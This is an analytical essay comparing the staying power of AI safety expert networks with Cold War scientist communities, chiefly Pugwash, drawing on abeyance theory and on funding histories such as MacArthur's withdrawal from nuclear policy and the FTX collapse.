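# The staying power of AI safety expert networks compared with Cold War scientist communities

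## What staying power means and what is being compared

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists and policy specialists discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. The first took place in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse recount in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018). The organisers invited them as individuals rather than as government representatives, which allowed Soviet and American scientists to talk at a time when they had few other channels. They aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in contact with one another and educate the public. Participants still attend in a personal capacity, and Pugwash has no formal membership, though it has national groups in over 30 countries, according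 to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

AI safety is a much younger field of research and policy. Its members work on severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend or that help someone build a biological weapon. They are employed by AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and some belong to two of these at once. For example, signatories of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, include the chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, both of whom are also professors. The signatories are senior and a poor sample of the field, but they give some idea of its spread across institutions.

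The AI safety community and the Cold War scientist communities are both expert networks, made up of specialists who work on a shared risk across many organisations and know one another. Political scientists call something close to this an "epistemic community". *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the term to AI researchers, and Christiansen and Simonen note in *Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) that observers have come to see Pugwash in the same way. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compared Pugwash with the dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cited it as a famous example of scientists doing their part. These writers mostly admire Pugwash's contribution to arms control treaties, which is a separate matter from whether AI safety could last as long as Pugwash has.

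Pugwash is a series of meetings, and most of the people who attend earn their living elsewhere, but many people in the AI safety field work on AI safety for a living. Pugwash can therefore hold fewer conferences when it runs short of money, whereas researchers lose their salaries when an AI safety non-profit does.

### Three ways to last

"Lasting" can mean that an organisation still exists, that its people and their knowledge persist, or that it still has influence. Pugwash has kept some of these more than others.

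Pugwash still exists as an organisation, and its *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a workshop that it held with two partners in Stockholm in June 2026. Its knowledge has been preserved less well. Christiansen and Simonen, who both hold posts inside Pugwash, describe a meeting in Italy in autumn 2022 at which they acknowledged that the "old guard" was getting old and that nobody had documented much of its work. They then carried out 36 interviews over about two years, often with people who had kept no diaries, to record some of that history in writing.

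Influence is the hardest of the three to establish. Kraft and colleagues point out that Pugwash worked as a quiet back channel and that many of the relevant records remain classified. They think it arguably shaped the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have shaped policy directly. Christiansen and Simonen call its impact on world politics "modest", a judgement that carries some weight because they are insiders. Pugwash has also outlasted some of the arms control progress it contributed to. Rethinking Security (2025) observed that the nuclear states, above all Russia and the United States, have undone much of the progress made in the last century.

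A network's organisation, knowledge and influence can last for different lengths of time because they need different things. An organisation needs a legal form, a little money and somebody to send out invitations. Knowledge survives only if people who remember it meet newcomers who want to learn it. Influence depends on someone in power being willing to listen, which no network controls.

Conversely, an organisation can decline while its people carry on elsewhere. *Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) gives the example of the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire, a French far-left party that grew quickly in 1968 and lost most of its base in the 1980s. Many of its activists moved into trade unions and campaigning associations, where the ideas and friendships survived. In the 1990s the same people helped to build new protest movements.

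Staying power is a network's ability to keep its people, knowledge and purpose through years of little money, progress or attention. The definition deliberately leaves out influence, because a network that has kept its people and knowledge can regain influence when the chance comes, while an organization without competent people cannot. A lull is a period of several years in which AI progress, AI investment or public concern about AI falls sharply. These need not fall together, and no lull was evident in December 2026, when AI was advancing very fast. The lull is a test condition here rather than a prediction.

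### A movement between its peaks

Sociologists have studied a related problem: how protest movements survive years when almost nobody wants to hear from them. They call this state abeyance. Researchers at the Australian National University describe it as a holding pattern in which the movement is not over. In 1983 Ephraim Mizruchi used the term for the ways societies contain marginal and dissident groups to keep the peace. In 1989, Johsua explains, the American sociologist Verta Taylor used it instead to ask how protest itself survives.

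Taylor studied the American women's movement between 1920, when the campaign for the vote succeeded, and the revival of the 1960s. Taylor found that the National Woman's Party, a small organisation led by the suffrage veteran Alice Paul, linked the campaign to the revival, which many scholars had treated as a fresh start. The study followed the party from 1945 into the 1960s. A popular 1947 book described feminists as severe neurotics, and the party was shrinking. Its membership fell from 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign to about 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, of whom it listed 200 as active.

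Taylor identified five characteristics that helped this remnant survive. Members stayed for a very long time (Taylor's word is temporality), and a small group that stays does more for continuity than a larger one that keeps changing. They were strongly committed to the purpose. In Johsua's reading, this commitment stops people from taking their energy elsewhere when rewards shrink and success looks remote. The group was exclusive, a small and fairly uniform elite. It was centralised, which gave it stability, coordination and enough technical skill to keep up a minimum of activity in the worst years. It also had its own culture, a shared way of seeing the world in which staying made sense even when outsiders thought it odd.

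The surviving core kept the network of activists alive, preserved a stock of goals and tactics, and gave members a collective identity with a sense of mission, according to Taylor's article as quoted in Kaftan (2020), *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance*. All three reached the next generation in fairly concrete form. Party members helped bring about President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and worked to get a ban on sex discrimination into the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women, the main liberal group of the revival, belonged to the old party.

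Exclusiveness also had drawbacks. In *Survival in the Doldrums*, a book-length history of the same years, Rupp and Taylor describe a community of mostly white, middle- and upper-class women, remote from black, labour and socialist movements and often very conservative. This narrowness made the group easy to hold together but left it no chance of leading a broad challenge on behalf of women. The party's leaders knowingly chose to keep it a small vanguard. Members fought over whether to expand in 1947 and again in 1953, and the party lost members both times. Centralisation caused trouble too, since part of the anger was about Paul's autocratic style. An expert network that restricted its membership during a lull could likewise expect more cohesion and fewer allies.

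Taylor's account may only partly carry over to AI safety. Kaftan reports an objection from Paul Bagguley, who studied the British women's movement and thought Taylor looked too narrowly at formal organisations. In Bagguley's view, loose networks risk going beyond abeyance and ceasing to exist. This is a concern for AI safety, which has many organisations but no central one like the National Woman's Party. Kaftan also cites Holland and Cable, who studied a local group in Knoxville, Tennessee, that twice went quiet and came back. They attributed this more to the group's internal workings than to political conditions. A political lull may therefore explain less about why a group goes quiet than one would think.

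In Kaftan's own case, the Turkish Women's Union won the vote in 1934 and dissolved itself the next year, and its members went to work in the ruling party's charities. Kaftan finds no effective women's organisation in Turkey from then until about 1960, and when women mobilised again, they did so largely inside left-wing groups. Kaftan calls this abeyance as well, although there is little sign of a committed core. Either a movement can return without one, or what returned in Turkey was a different movement. The second possibility is the worrying one for a field whose value lies in technical knowledge, because a later generation that took up the cause from scratch would have to rediscover the research.

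### Five features and how each should work in a lull

Taylor's characteristics describe volunteers. Money and employers also matter in a professional field, and five features seem most likely to decide how it would fare.

Funding concentration is the share of a field's or an organisation's income that comes from its one or few largest donors. A single loyal donor can sustain a field through a lull, because one person's conviction is enough to keep the money coming after others lose interest. But the field loses everything if that donor has a change of mind or goes bankrupt. Suppose that any given donor has a one-in-five chance of leaving during a lull. A field with one donor then has a one-in-five chance of losing all its income. With ten equal donors who decide independently, the expected loss is still a fifth of the field's income, but the chance of losing everything falls to about one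 in ten million. The chance is that low only because the donors are independent. If all ten made their money from AI shares, a crash could remove them together, and the field would be little safer than with one donor.

The second feature is how closely experts are tied to the organisations they worry about. In AI these are the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For Pugwash they were governments, and Christiansen and Simonen note that most participants had some access to policymakers, often as advisers. Close ties give experts knowledge and a chance to be heard. *Activism by the AI Community* listed access to top corporate and political decision-makers as one reason AI researchers were persuasive. These ties also bring salaries that do not depend on charity. In a lull they could hurt the field, because companies cut staff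 when investment dries up, and a safety team has fewer outside defenders if the public has lost interest.

Academic anchoring means having members whose salaries and standing come from permanent university or academy posts rather than from the cause. A physics professor who attended Pugwash meetings drew the same salary whether or not anyone cared about nuclear war that year. *Social Movement Continuity and Abeyance* (Crossley, 2013) offers partial support. From 75 interviews and a survey of 1,400 students at three American campuses, Crossley concluded that universities give a welcoming home to feminism in abeyance, often in unexpected places such as multicultural sororities and student government. But students leave after a few years, so the study supports the idea that universities shelter movements but has little bearing on permanent salaries. Anchoring also has a weakness, because a professor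 whom the cause does not pay can drop it for another topic without losing salary or standing.

Staying power also depends on generational recruitment, which is how a network finds and trains people to replace its current members. A lull reduces the number of newcomers, and the damage appears later, when a generation retires and there are too few people to replace it. In the model in *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, each cohort of activists forms a lasting identity from the conditions when it joins. The cohorts that stay give a movement continuity, and it changes as new ones replace them. On this model, people who joined AI safety during a boom would carry the boom's expectations into a lull, and it is hard to predict whether they would stay.

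Turnover is the rate at which people join and leave. Taylor's finding applies most directly here, and arithmetic shows why. If 5 per cent of members leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 77 per cent remain after five years, compared with about 33 per cent if 20 per cent leave each year. Real departures are less regular, and the first to leave may be those with the best offers elsewhere. But people who leave a safety group for a ministry or a university department take their knowledge with them, as the French activists did when they joined the unions, and they may come back.

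### Choosing cases, and the trouble with survivors

Eight cases test these features. The two nuclear cases are Pugwash and the MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear policy between 2021 and 2024. The other six come from AI safety. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund tests the field's dependence on donors, and Anthropic's stock-market listing is relevant to its ties to AI companies. The Future of Humanity Institute gave researchers an academic base until it closed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the field's closest equivalent to Pugwash, MATS trains new researchers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked through years when few people took its subject seriously.

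The list includes a closure, a collapse and a withdrawal because a study of survivors alone can mistake common traits for causes of survival. If twenty small networks of scientists were all poor, informal and high-minded, and eighteen folded, a historian who examined only the other two might credit those traits for their survival. The scientists' movement of 1945 to 1950 drew on the same sort of people as Pugwash, including Rotblat, but faded quickly. Taylor's study is also limited to a survivor, since the National Woman's Party lasted until the revival and Taylor did not compare it with similar groups that died. Groups that lasted are also easier to study. Pugwash has an archive, a secretariat and members willing to give interviews, while a network that broke up after three years usually has none of these.

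Even so, a single case can show that a feature is not necessary, if a network lasted without it, or not sufficient, if a network had it and failed anyway. Eight cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially since several features usually change at once.

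## Pugwash: how a poor network of scientists lasted

Pugwash's founders had no money for their first meeting. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. It warned that hydrogen bombs endangered the human race and asked scientists to meet and discuss what to do. The organisers wrote to wealthy people in several countries and got a few small contributions and a number of refusals. Two rich men made serious offers, but each wanted to choose the location. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo, and Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways, wanted them at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village. Russell's circle disliked conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel too uncertain,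 so they went back to Eaton.

### The patron and the break with him

Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, in July 1957 and March 1958. In *Patronage Impossible*, Sachse (2020) found from the minutes and letters of the committee that ran Pugwash that Eaton also supplied the administration. Eaton's personal assistant, Betty Royon, and her secretaries typed papers at the last minute and worked overnight so that participants had a record of each day's talks the next morning. At the second conference, they and a young British radiobiologist, Patricia Lindop, got through nearly 1,000 pages. Royon's office later sent a questionnaire about the future of Pugwash to 35,000 scientists.

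In July 1959 the scientists tried holding a meeting without Eaton's money or staff, at Baden near Vienna. Rotblat afterwards judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably because of poor organisation. Some very heated sessions about the stalled negotiations on a nuclear test ban may also have contributed. A month later they were back in Pugwash at Eaton's expense. Their appeals to other donors had not gone much better. About a dozen people gave a total of $24,000 to bring American participants to the 1958 conference in Austria, and $10,000 of that came from Eaton.

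Eaton was a problem because he had strong opinions and a press office. In May 1958 he said on national television that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than the Gestapo's had ever been. In May 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stayed away from the opening of a summit in Paris and insulted President Eisenhower at a press conference. The next day Khrushchev delayed his flight to chat with Eaton and his wife in front of the cameras. Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize that July. He also ran other conferences at Pugwash, including some for college presidents, and neither he nor the newspapers did much to distinguish them from the scientists' meetings.

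All this embarrassed the Americans far more than the Russians. The committee had planned a conference in Moscow for 1960, a presidential election year, and American scientists were pulling out because they feared attacks at home. In September Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who was likely to become John F. Kennedy's science adviser, told the committee that the Americans had spent two years trying to persuade their government to support Pugwash and seemed close to succeeding. A few days later a news agency quoted Eaton on the coming Moscow session of "his" conference.

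The committee had wanted to avoid an open break with Eaton because its members feared what he could do to them in the press, but its three American members now broke with him publicly. In the October issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which one of them edited, they wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content. He could no longer pay for them, and he could attend only as a guest.

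Pugwash thereby lost its main patron and its administrative support. Aleksandr Topchiev, the leading Soviet member, had said that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and Sachse agrees. But Eaton's money also kept other funders away. Some months before the break, the Ford Foundation had turned Pugwash down, partly because it found the group too political and partly because it believed Eaton was already paying. Relying on one donor therefore hurt Pugwash even before he left, because Eaton put off the foundations and government advisers it most wanted to attract.

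The advisers did go to Moscow when the conference finally took place at the end of November 1960. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow both attended, and both then worked for Kennedy. The break was only part of the reason they went, because the election was over by then and Wiesner had been willing to go in any case. Foundation money arrived about five years later.

### How to be nearly insolvent for years

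The best figures for those years come from a literature review by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It paid for the review to learn what philanthropy had achieved. Karnofsky (2019) quoted the review at length for Open Philanthropy's readers in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

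In 1963 the leaders of the US Pugwash group thought they needed $50,000 for the year, or about $410,000 in 2019 money. In most years they got roughly half that. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and spent all but $500 of it. By October 1965 they had $12,418 and expected another $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, but they still had $26,450 of costs to meet, so they were about $9,000 short. The Ford Foundation then began to give substantial help, at one point about $20,000 a year, which was almost as much as the group's whole income in 1964. By the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000. Ford had replaced the group's earlier dominant donor, who had given interviews about Khrushchev.

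These sums cover only the US group. Each national group paid for its own scientists' travel and sent the central committee an agreed amount every year. In the 1960s the host country's science academy paid for each conference, according to Kraft and colleagues. The organisers also saved on fares by meeting just before or after a large scientific conference in the same city.

Pugwash could keep going with little money because others covered most of its costs. Universities and academies paid the scientists, and the hosts paid for the conferences. Pugwash still had to pay for travel, a few staff and an office, but it could cut back on all three, so a budget gap of a third meant a smaller meeting rather than closure. When travel money ran short, fewer scientists came, and those from remote countries were the most likely to miss out. The committee went without a central office for years because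 it could not be sure of affording one.

Relying on the academies also spread the risk, because if one government lost patience with Pugwash, an academy elsewhere could host the next conference. But many of these academies had close ties to the state, and in China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany the national scientific institutions acted as go-betweens for Pugwash scientists and their governments. The hosts paid partly because their governments saw some use in the meetings. If governments in general had stopped caring about contact between the blocs, many hosts might have withdrawn at the same time.

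Total philanthropic giving is much larger today, and Karnofsky doubted that leading scientists who ran such influential conferences would now have trouble finding $500,000 a year. That may be too hopeful, because a general shortage of philanthropy was only part of the problem. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe research by the historian Paul Rubinson on the US group, which found that funders suspected Pugwash of left-wing sympathies and gave to less contentious causes. A network that falls out of political favour could meet the same reluctance even in a much richer world. Money for nuclear work is also still unreliable, as the MacArthur Foundation's departure in the 2020s showed.

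### Advisers, academicians and an interpreter from the KGB

Pugwash's ties to governments differed sharply on the two sides of the Iron Curtain. Western scientists were free to criticise their governments, and officials distrusted many of them for it. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the American editor of the *Bulletin*, were both political outsiders. In the Soviet bloc, the state picked participants it considered reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards, but these participants could reach top officials. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the paradox of state strength, in which a centralised dictatorship allows its experts little freedom but gives the approved ones direct access to its leaders. Kraft and Sachse argue that Pugwash depended on accommodating this imbalance. The Western organisers knew that their Soviet colleagues were supervised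 and that talking to them was a way to communicate with the Kremlin.

After 1960 the Western side also gained access to government. Advisers such as George Kistiakowsky, Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi travelled to the conferences in Vermont, Cambridge and London over the next two years. The British government had at first regarded the meetings as communist fronts, but it then asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a scientifically strong and politically dependable team for Moscow. Soon it was trying to influence who went and what they would say. Pugwash had worked hard to interest governments and now had to protect its independence from them.

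An older British group, the Atomic Scientists' Association, had failed to do that. British scientists set it up in March 1946 to argue for international control of nuclear energy, and Rotblat was its executive vice-president. When Britain decided to build its own bomb, the vice-presidents close to the government in effect vetoed any statement against nuclear weapons. The association lost its influence and dissolved in 1959, as Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash*. It had drawn on the same sort of scientists as Pugwash, including Rotblat, so academic standing alone did not keep a group going. Unlike the association, Pugwash had a committee from several countries, which made it harder for the friends of any one government to silence it, though the Americans still more or less dictated terms in 1960.

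Critics in the West made the opposite accusation, that Pugwash was a tool of Soviet propaganda. The Soviet Union was campaigning abroad for nuclear disarmament while building up its own arsenal. Pugwash wanted disarmament too, and anyone in the West who discussed it with Soviet scientists risked being called a communist or a dupe. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences.

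Rotblat replied that the Soviet government had tried to use Pugwash and failed. In 1960 it was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked the committee to send delegates. Some members were inclined to agree, but Rotblat argued that the congress was obvious propaganda and that attending would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he won the argument. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal.

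Rotblat's account of one refused invitation, given some forty years later in defence of his life's work, is not enough to refute the charge. The Soviet delegation's interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, worked for the KGB, and his presence limited what his colleagues could say in meetings. Rotblat also wrote that the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent its best people, who were not afraid to disagree with official policy. Kraft and Sachse instead describe scientists under strict control, though an eminent physicist could also have been supervised.

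Sachse's evidence from the minutes supports Rotblat on the main point. In September 1960 the Soviet members agreed to keep the meetings private, restrict publicity and rein in Eaton, a favourite of Khrushchev's. They wanted to reach decision-makers in Washington, which they could not do through a body that Americans dismissed as a Soviet front. Moscow hoped to gain from Pugwash, but this gave it a reason to leave Pugwash some independence.

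### Professors, invitations and people who stayed

The founders had careers before Pugwash. Most were physicists of about the same age who had made their names in the 1930s, and they were used to authority and academic politics. Later leaders were fairly similar. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2003), the organization's own account of its history, lists Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, a physics professor in Milan, as secretary general and Marie Muller, a professor of international politics in Pretoria, as chair of the council. None of the officers took pay.

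Some of the most famous participants, who did not need Pugwash for a living, drifted away. Russell spent more and more of his time on street protest with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In the early 1960s, the committee came to regard the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Leo Szilard as troublesome, and both became less involved. Within a few years of its first meeting, Pugwash had lost its patron and much of the attention of its best-known founders, but it kept growing. It seems to have depended less on its celebrities than on a few organisers who stayed.

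People could join Pugwash only by invitation from its committee, often on a personal recommendation. Anyone who had attended one conference counted as a "Pugwashite", but might not be invited again. National groups, which numbered ten in 1962, 22 in 1967 and more than 30 by 1972, found suitable people in their own countries. They gave Pugwash a supply of established scientists without the expense of training anyone. Pugwash has also had student and young-professional groups, a more deliberate way of reaching the next generation.

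This method had limits. Kraft and Sachse suggest that the founders trusted one another partly because they were alike in age, profession and experience of the war, a similarity that a committee cannot reproduce through recruitment. Pugwash also had to compete for talent. Sachse notes that many of the best younger scientists were developing weapons in Californian laboratories and closed Soviet cities, where each side's work made the other's seem necessary. In 2022, insiders worried about an ageing "old guard" whose work nobody had written down, which was a late effect of choosing people who were already senior.

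Turnover among the organisers was very low. Rotblat became secretary in 1957 and was secretary general from 1959 to 1973. He held the committee's only permanent seat while the others rotated, so someone always remembered the earlier arguments. He was still writing in defence of Pugwash in 2001, 44 years after the first conference. Ruth Adams came to that conference as Rabinowitch's assistant and took part in the discussions. She later edited the *Bulletin* and went to 30 Pugwash meetings in all. The Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich joined the committee in 1963 and served for many years.

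Ordinary participants seem to have returned often too. By 1967 about 430 scientists had been to at least one conference. The London conference of 1962 had 175 delegates. If all of them were scientists, the decade's other conferences, held once or twice a year, added only about 255 more.

Later figures allow a rougher estimate. Pugwash reported more than 275 meetings by September 2002, with a total attendance of more than 4,000 "scientists and other individuals". The 4,000 must be separate people, because 275 meetings of only 20 people each would make 5,500 attendances. Pugwash put its annual conference at 150 to 250 people and its workshops at 20 to 50. If 45 of the meetings were annual conferences and the rest were workshops, there would have been between about 11,000 and 23,000 attendances, or roughly three to six meetings per person. The early conferences were smaller, so the lower end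 is more plausible. The average also hides the difference between someone like Adams and someone who came once. Probably a small core returned for decades while a much larger number of people came only briefly. That core would resemble the long-serving remnant in Taylor's account of abeyance, except that Pugwash kept bringing in new people around it.

### Did its influence last?

The case for Pugwash's influence rests mainly on two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. The Urban Institute's review cites people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited the Pugwash conferences with helping to bring about both treaties. Karnofsky thought this a fairly strong case but noted that he had not seen a detailed study of the impact.

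Sachse describes how Pugwash may have helped with the 1963 test ban. Wiesner and Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the 1958 Geneva test-ban talks, got to know each other better through the conferences. Such contacts helped keep the effort for a test ban going through the Berlin and Cuba crises. In his book on the Soviet side, Evangelista also credits Pugwash with a role in preparing the 1972 treaty.

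It is hard to say how much credit Pugwash deserves for the 1963 treaty, because it was not the only unofficial channel. Norman Cousins, an American journalist, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty was signed in August 1963. More seriously, Rubinson argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped to preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and put a complete test ban out of reach. If he is right, Pugwash affected policy partly in a direction its founders would not have chosen. Negotiators' testimony makes it likely that the conferences contributed to the two treaties, but it cannot establish that either would have failed without them.

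Pugwash's influence was just as hard to judge at the time. According to the review, Pugwash may have influenced Soviet policy most in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons, though he may have overstated their role out of courtesy to an elderly campaigner. Two of Gorbachev's advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended the conferences. Yet in 1987, when the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, writers in *The Scientist*, a magazine for researchers, were arguing over whether Pugwash was fading. Outsiders can underestimate or overestimate the influence of a network that works in private.

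Pugwash's age is poor evidence of its influence, because an organisation that costs so little can go on meeting long after officials have lost interest. Kraft and Sachse seem too generous when they suggest that longevity is itself a measure of how useful Pugwash was to policymakers. They are more cautious about détente, the easing of East-West tension in the 1960s and 1970s. Pugwash welcomed the treaties of those years, but the treaties may also have weakened it by making the danger seem less urgent, and historians have yet to find out whether they did. Détente was the closest Pugwash came to a lull during the Cold War. Attendance still held up, with 223 people from 47 countries at the 1977 conference in Munich, although that was a twentieth-anniversary celebration and may have drawn more people than a normal year.

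It was a mild test in any case, because the weapons still existed, governments were still negotiating about them, and the academies had reasons to keep paying. Pugwash has never had to survive several years when hardly anyone in power cared about nuclear weapons.

By 2003 Pugwash had small offices in Rome, London, Geneva and Washington, with three full-time staff in total, and was still holding eight to twelve meetings a year. Individuals, foundations, governments and the national groups paid the running costs, and the host group usually paid for the meeting, much as the academies had done forty years earlier. Pugwash had never had a large staff, so the small one in 2003 is not a sign of decline. Its position had changed more than its finances. In 1957 it offered one of the few ways for Soviet and Western scientists to talk about nuclear weapons. By 2003 it acknowledged that a much wider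 range of unofficial channels existed.

The number of national groups may have fallen since then. Pugwash counted about 50 in 2003, while British Pugwash now reports groups in over 30 countries, but the two may count differently. Pugwash still holds meetings, including on newer subjects. After the Stockholm workshop on the effects of nuclear war in June 2026, it held a meeting in July on AI and nuclear war.

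## The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear policy, 2021 to 2024

Most American groups that work on nuclear policy cannot operate as cheaply as Pugwash, because they pay their own staff. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large private foundation in Chicago, had supported work on global security since 1984 and was one of the two biggest private donors to these groups. In 2021 it told them that it was leaving. Many people had come to see nuclear weapons as an abstract problem after the Cold War ended, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Because the groups had already worked for thirty years with little public attention, it is easier to see the effect of losing a donor by itself.

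### A goal with a deadline

In 2015 MacArthur reorganised its giving around four "big bets", large programmes that were meant to end after a set time. The nuclear programme aimed to stop the production of uranium and plutonium that could fuel weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's own account, puts the cost at $100 million between 2015 and 2020. It also gives two targets: a stronger system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

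These were ambitious targets for a foundation that could only pay for research, advocacy and unofficial talks. Meeting them also depended on governments whose policies were moving in the opposite direction. In 2018, for instance, the United States pulled out of the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme.

Each big bet had a review at its midpoint. In the nuclear review, the consulting firm ORS Impact reported in 2020 that MacArthur's grantees had supplied governments with credible policy ideas and kept communication channels open between hostile states. But the firm saw no "line of sight" from this work to the two targets. The board decided to wind the programme down, with $30 million of final grants over three years.

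The missed targets explain why MacArthur gave up this bet, but not why it left the nuclear field altogether. The Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit that MacArthur supported, asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the board had not chosen a more attainable nuclear goal. The programme's fixed term doesn't fully explain the exit either, since MacArthur later acknowledged that it had ended the programme earlier than planned.

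A commenter on an essay by the philanthropy writer Benjamin Todd, *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* (2024), attributed MacArthur's exit to internal politics and changed priorities. The commenter also quoted the consultants' warning against reading their report as a verdict on the wider field. This explanation is one person's understanding, but it fits the timing better than the official account does.

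Meanwhile, the nuclear danger was growing. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) listed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, North Korea's growing stockpile, Iran's progress towards a bomb and the risk of a war over Taiwan. She also expected New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, to expire in February 2026 without a successor, which it did. MacArthur had decided to leave the field before the invasion, but it was still making its final grants for almost two years afterwards and did not reverse its decision.

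MacArthur based its funding decisions on its own strategy rather than on the level of nuclear threat. The field's income did not recover when nuclear weapons became frightening again, at least not through MacArthur, its most important donor. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon offered the partial explanation that decades of successful arms control had led people to take its gains for granted and forget that philanthropy had helped pay for the work.

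### How large the loss was

Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, and had access to the best data on nuclear giving. She estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year, with about $15 million, just under a third, coming from MacArthur. Inside Philanthropy put MacArthur's giving at around $20 million a year. The two estimates probably differ only because they cover different years. The Arms Control Association counted $104 million in grants since 2014, which averages $15 million a year over seven years or $21 million over five.

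Press reports, however, described a halving. The Manifold forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists annual totals from the database that Toma used, and these explain most of the discrepancy between a third and a half. Private nuclear funding reached $83.7 million in 2018, then dropped to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur's usual $15 million was close to a third of the total in a normal year (29 per cent of the average for 2016 to 2021), but about half of the average for 2020 and 2021, when it was leaving the field. *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, put MacArthur's share of the previous year's money even higher, at nearly 60 per cent.

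The same totals show that MacArthur did not start the decline. Annual funding fell by $50 million between 2018 and 2020, while MacArthur was still giving, and that drop was more than three times what MacArthur gave in an average year. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because a few large multi-year grants can inflate the total for the year a donor approves them.

Foundations had been leaving the field since the 1980s. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a MacArthur vice-president's count of the foundations that made grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 by 1994. More left in the 2000s, among them the Ford Foundation, which had once rescued the American Pugwash group. Many non-profits turned to governments instead, until that money shrank too. MacArthur became so important partly because it stayed while others left, and a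 field can come to depend on one donor in this way without anyone choosing it.

Toma's forecast of the damage looks mild next to these figures. She expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, starting after 2023. MacArthur's $15 million a year would disappear, but Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had announced a nuclear programme of around $10 million a year under Carl Robichaud, formerly the nuclear grantmaker at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Toma listed Longview's future giving as an uncertainty, but asked only whether it would increase.

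Todd explains that the $10 million for Longview's nuclear programme was to come from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with its parent company in November 2022. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, the programme's announcement, was amended the next month to list the budget as "to be determined". Longview had about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023. With that amount in place of the $10 million, the funding gap Toma describes grows from $5 million to $14.5 million a year.

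AI safety's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, did not fill the gap. It was concentrating on AI and biosecurity, and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, records a grant of just $500,000 over two years for Longview's nuclear work. Within two years the nuclear field had lost its largest donor to a change of strategy and that donor's expected replacement to a bankruptcy. The two events were unrelated, so a field can lose even independent donors in quick succession.

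### Three years' notice

MacArthur left more carefully than FTX did. Its final programme continued to give about $10 million a year until 2023. Ten "anchor" organisations that MacArthur considered essential to the field received $12.8 million, roughly half of the money that the evaluators examined. Each got an average of about $430,000 a year, which it could spend as it liked. Most of the rest paid for bringing in new people, research that questioned nuclear deterrence, and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

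Advance notice mattered because some groups depended heavily on the foundation. The Arms Control Association got $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur in 2021. If it had lost the grant overnight and cut staff in proportion, it would have lost about three of its 11.5 full-time posts. John Tierney told supporters of another Washington group, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that it was losing $335,000 a year. Toma's map of who funded whom also showed organisations with hardly any major donors besides MacArthur.

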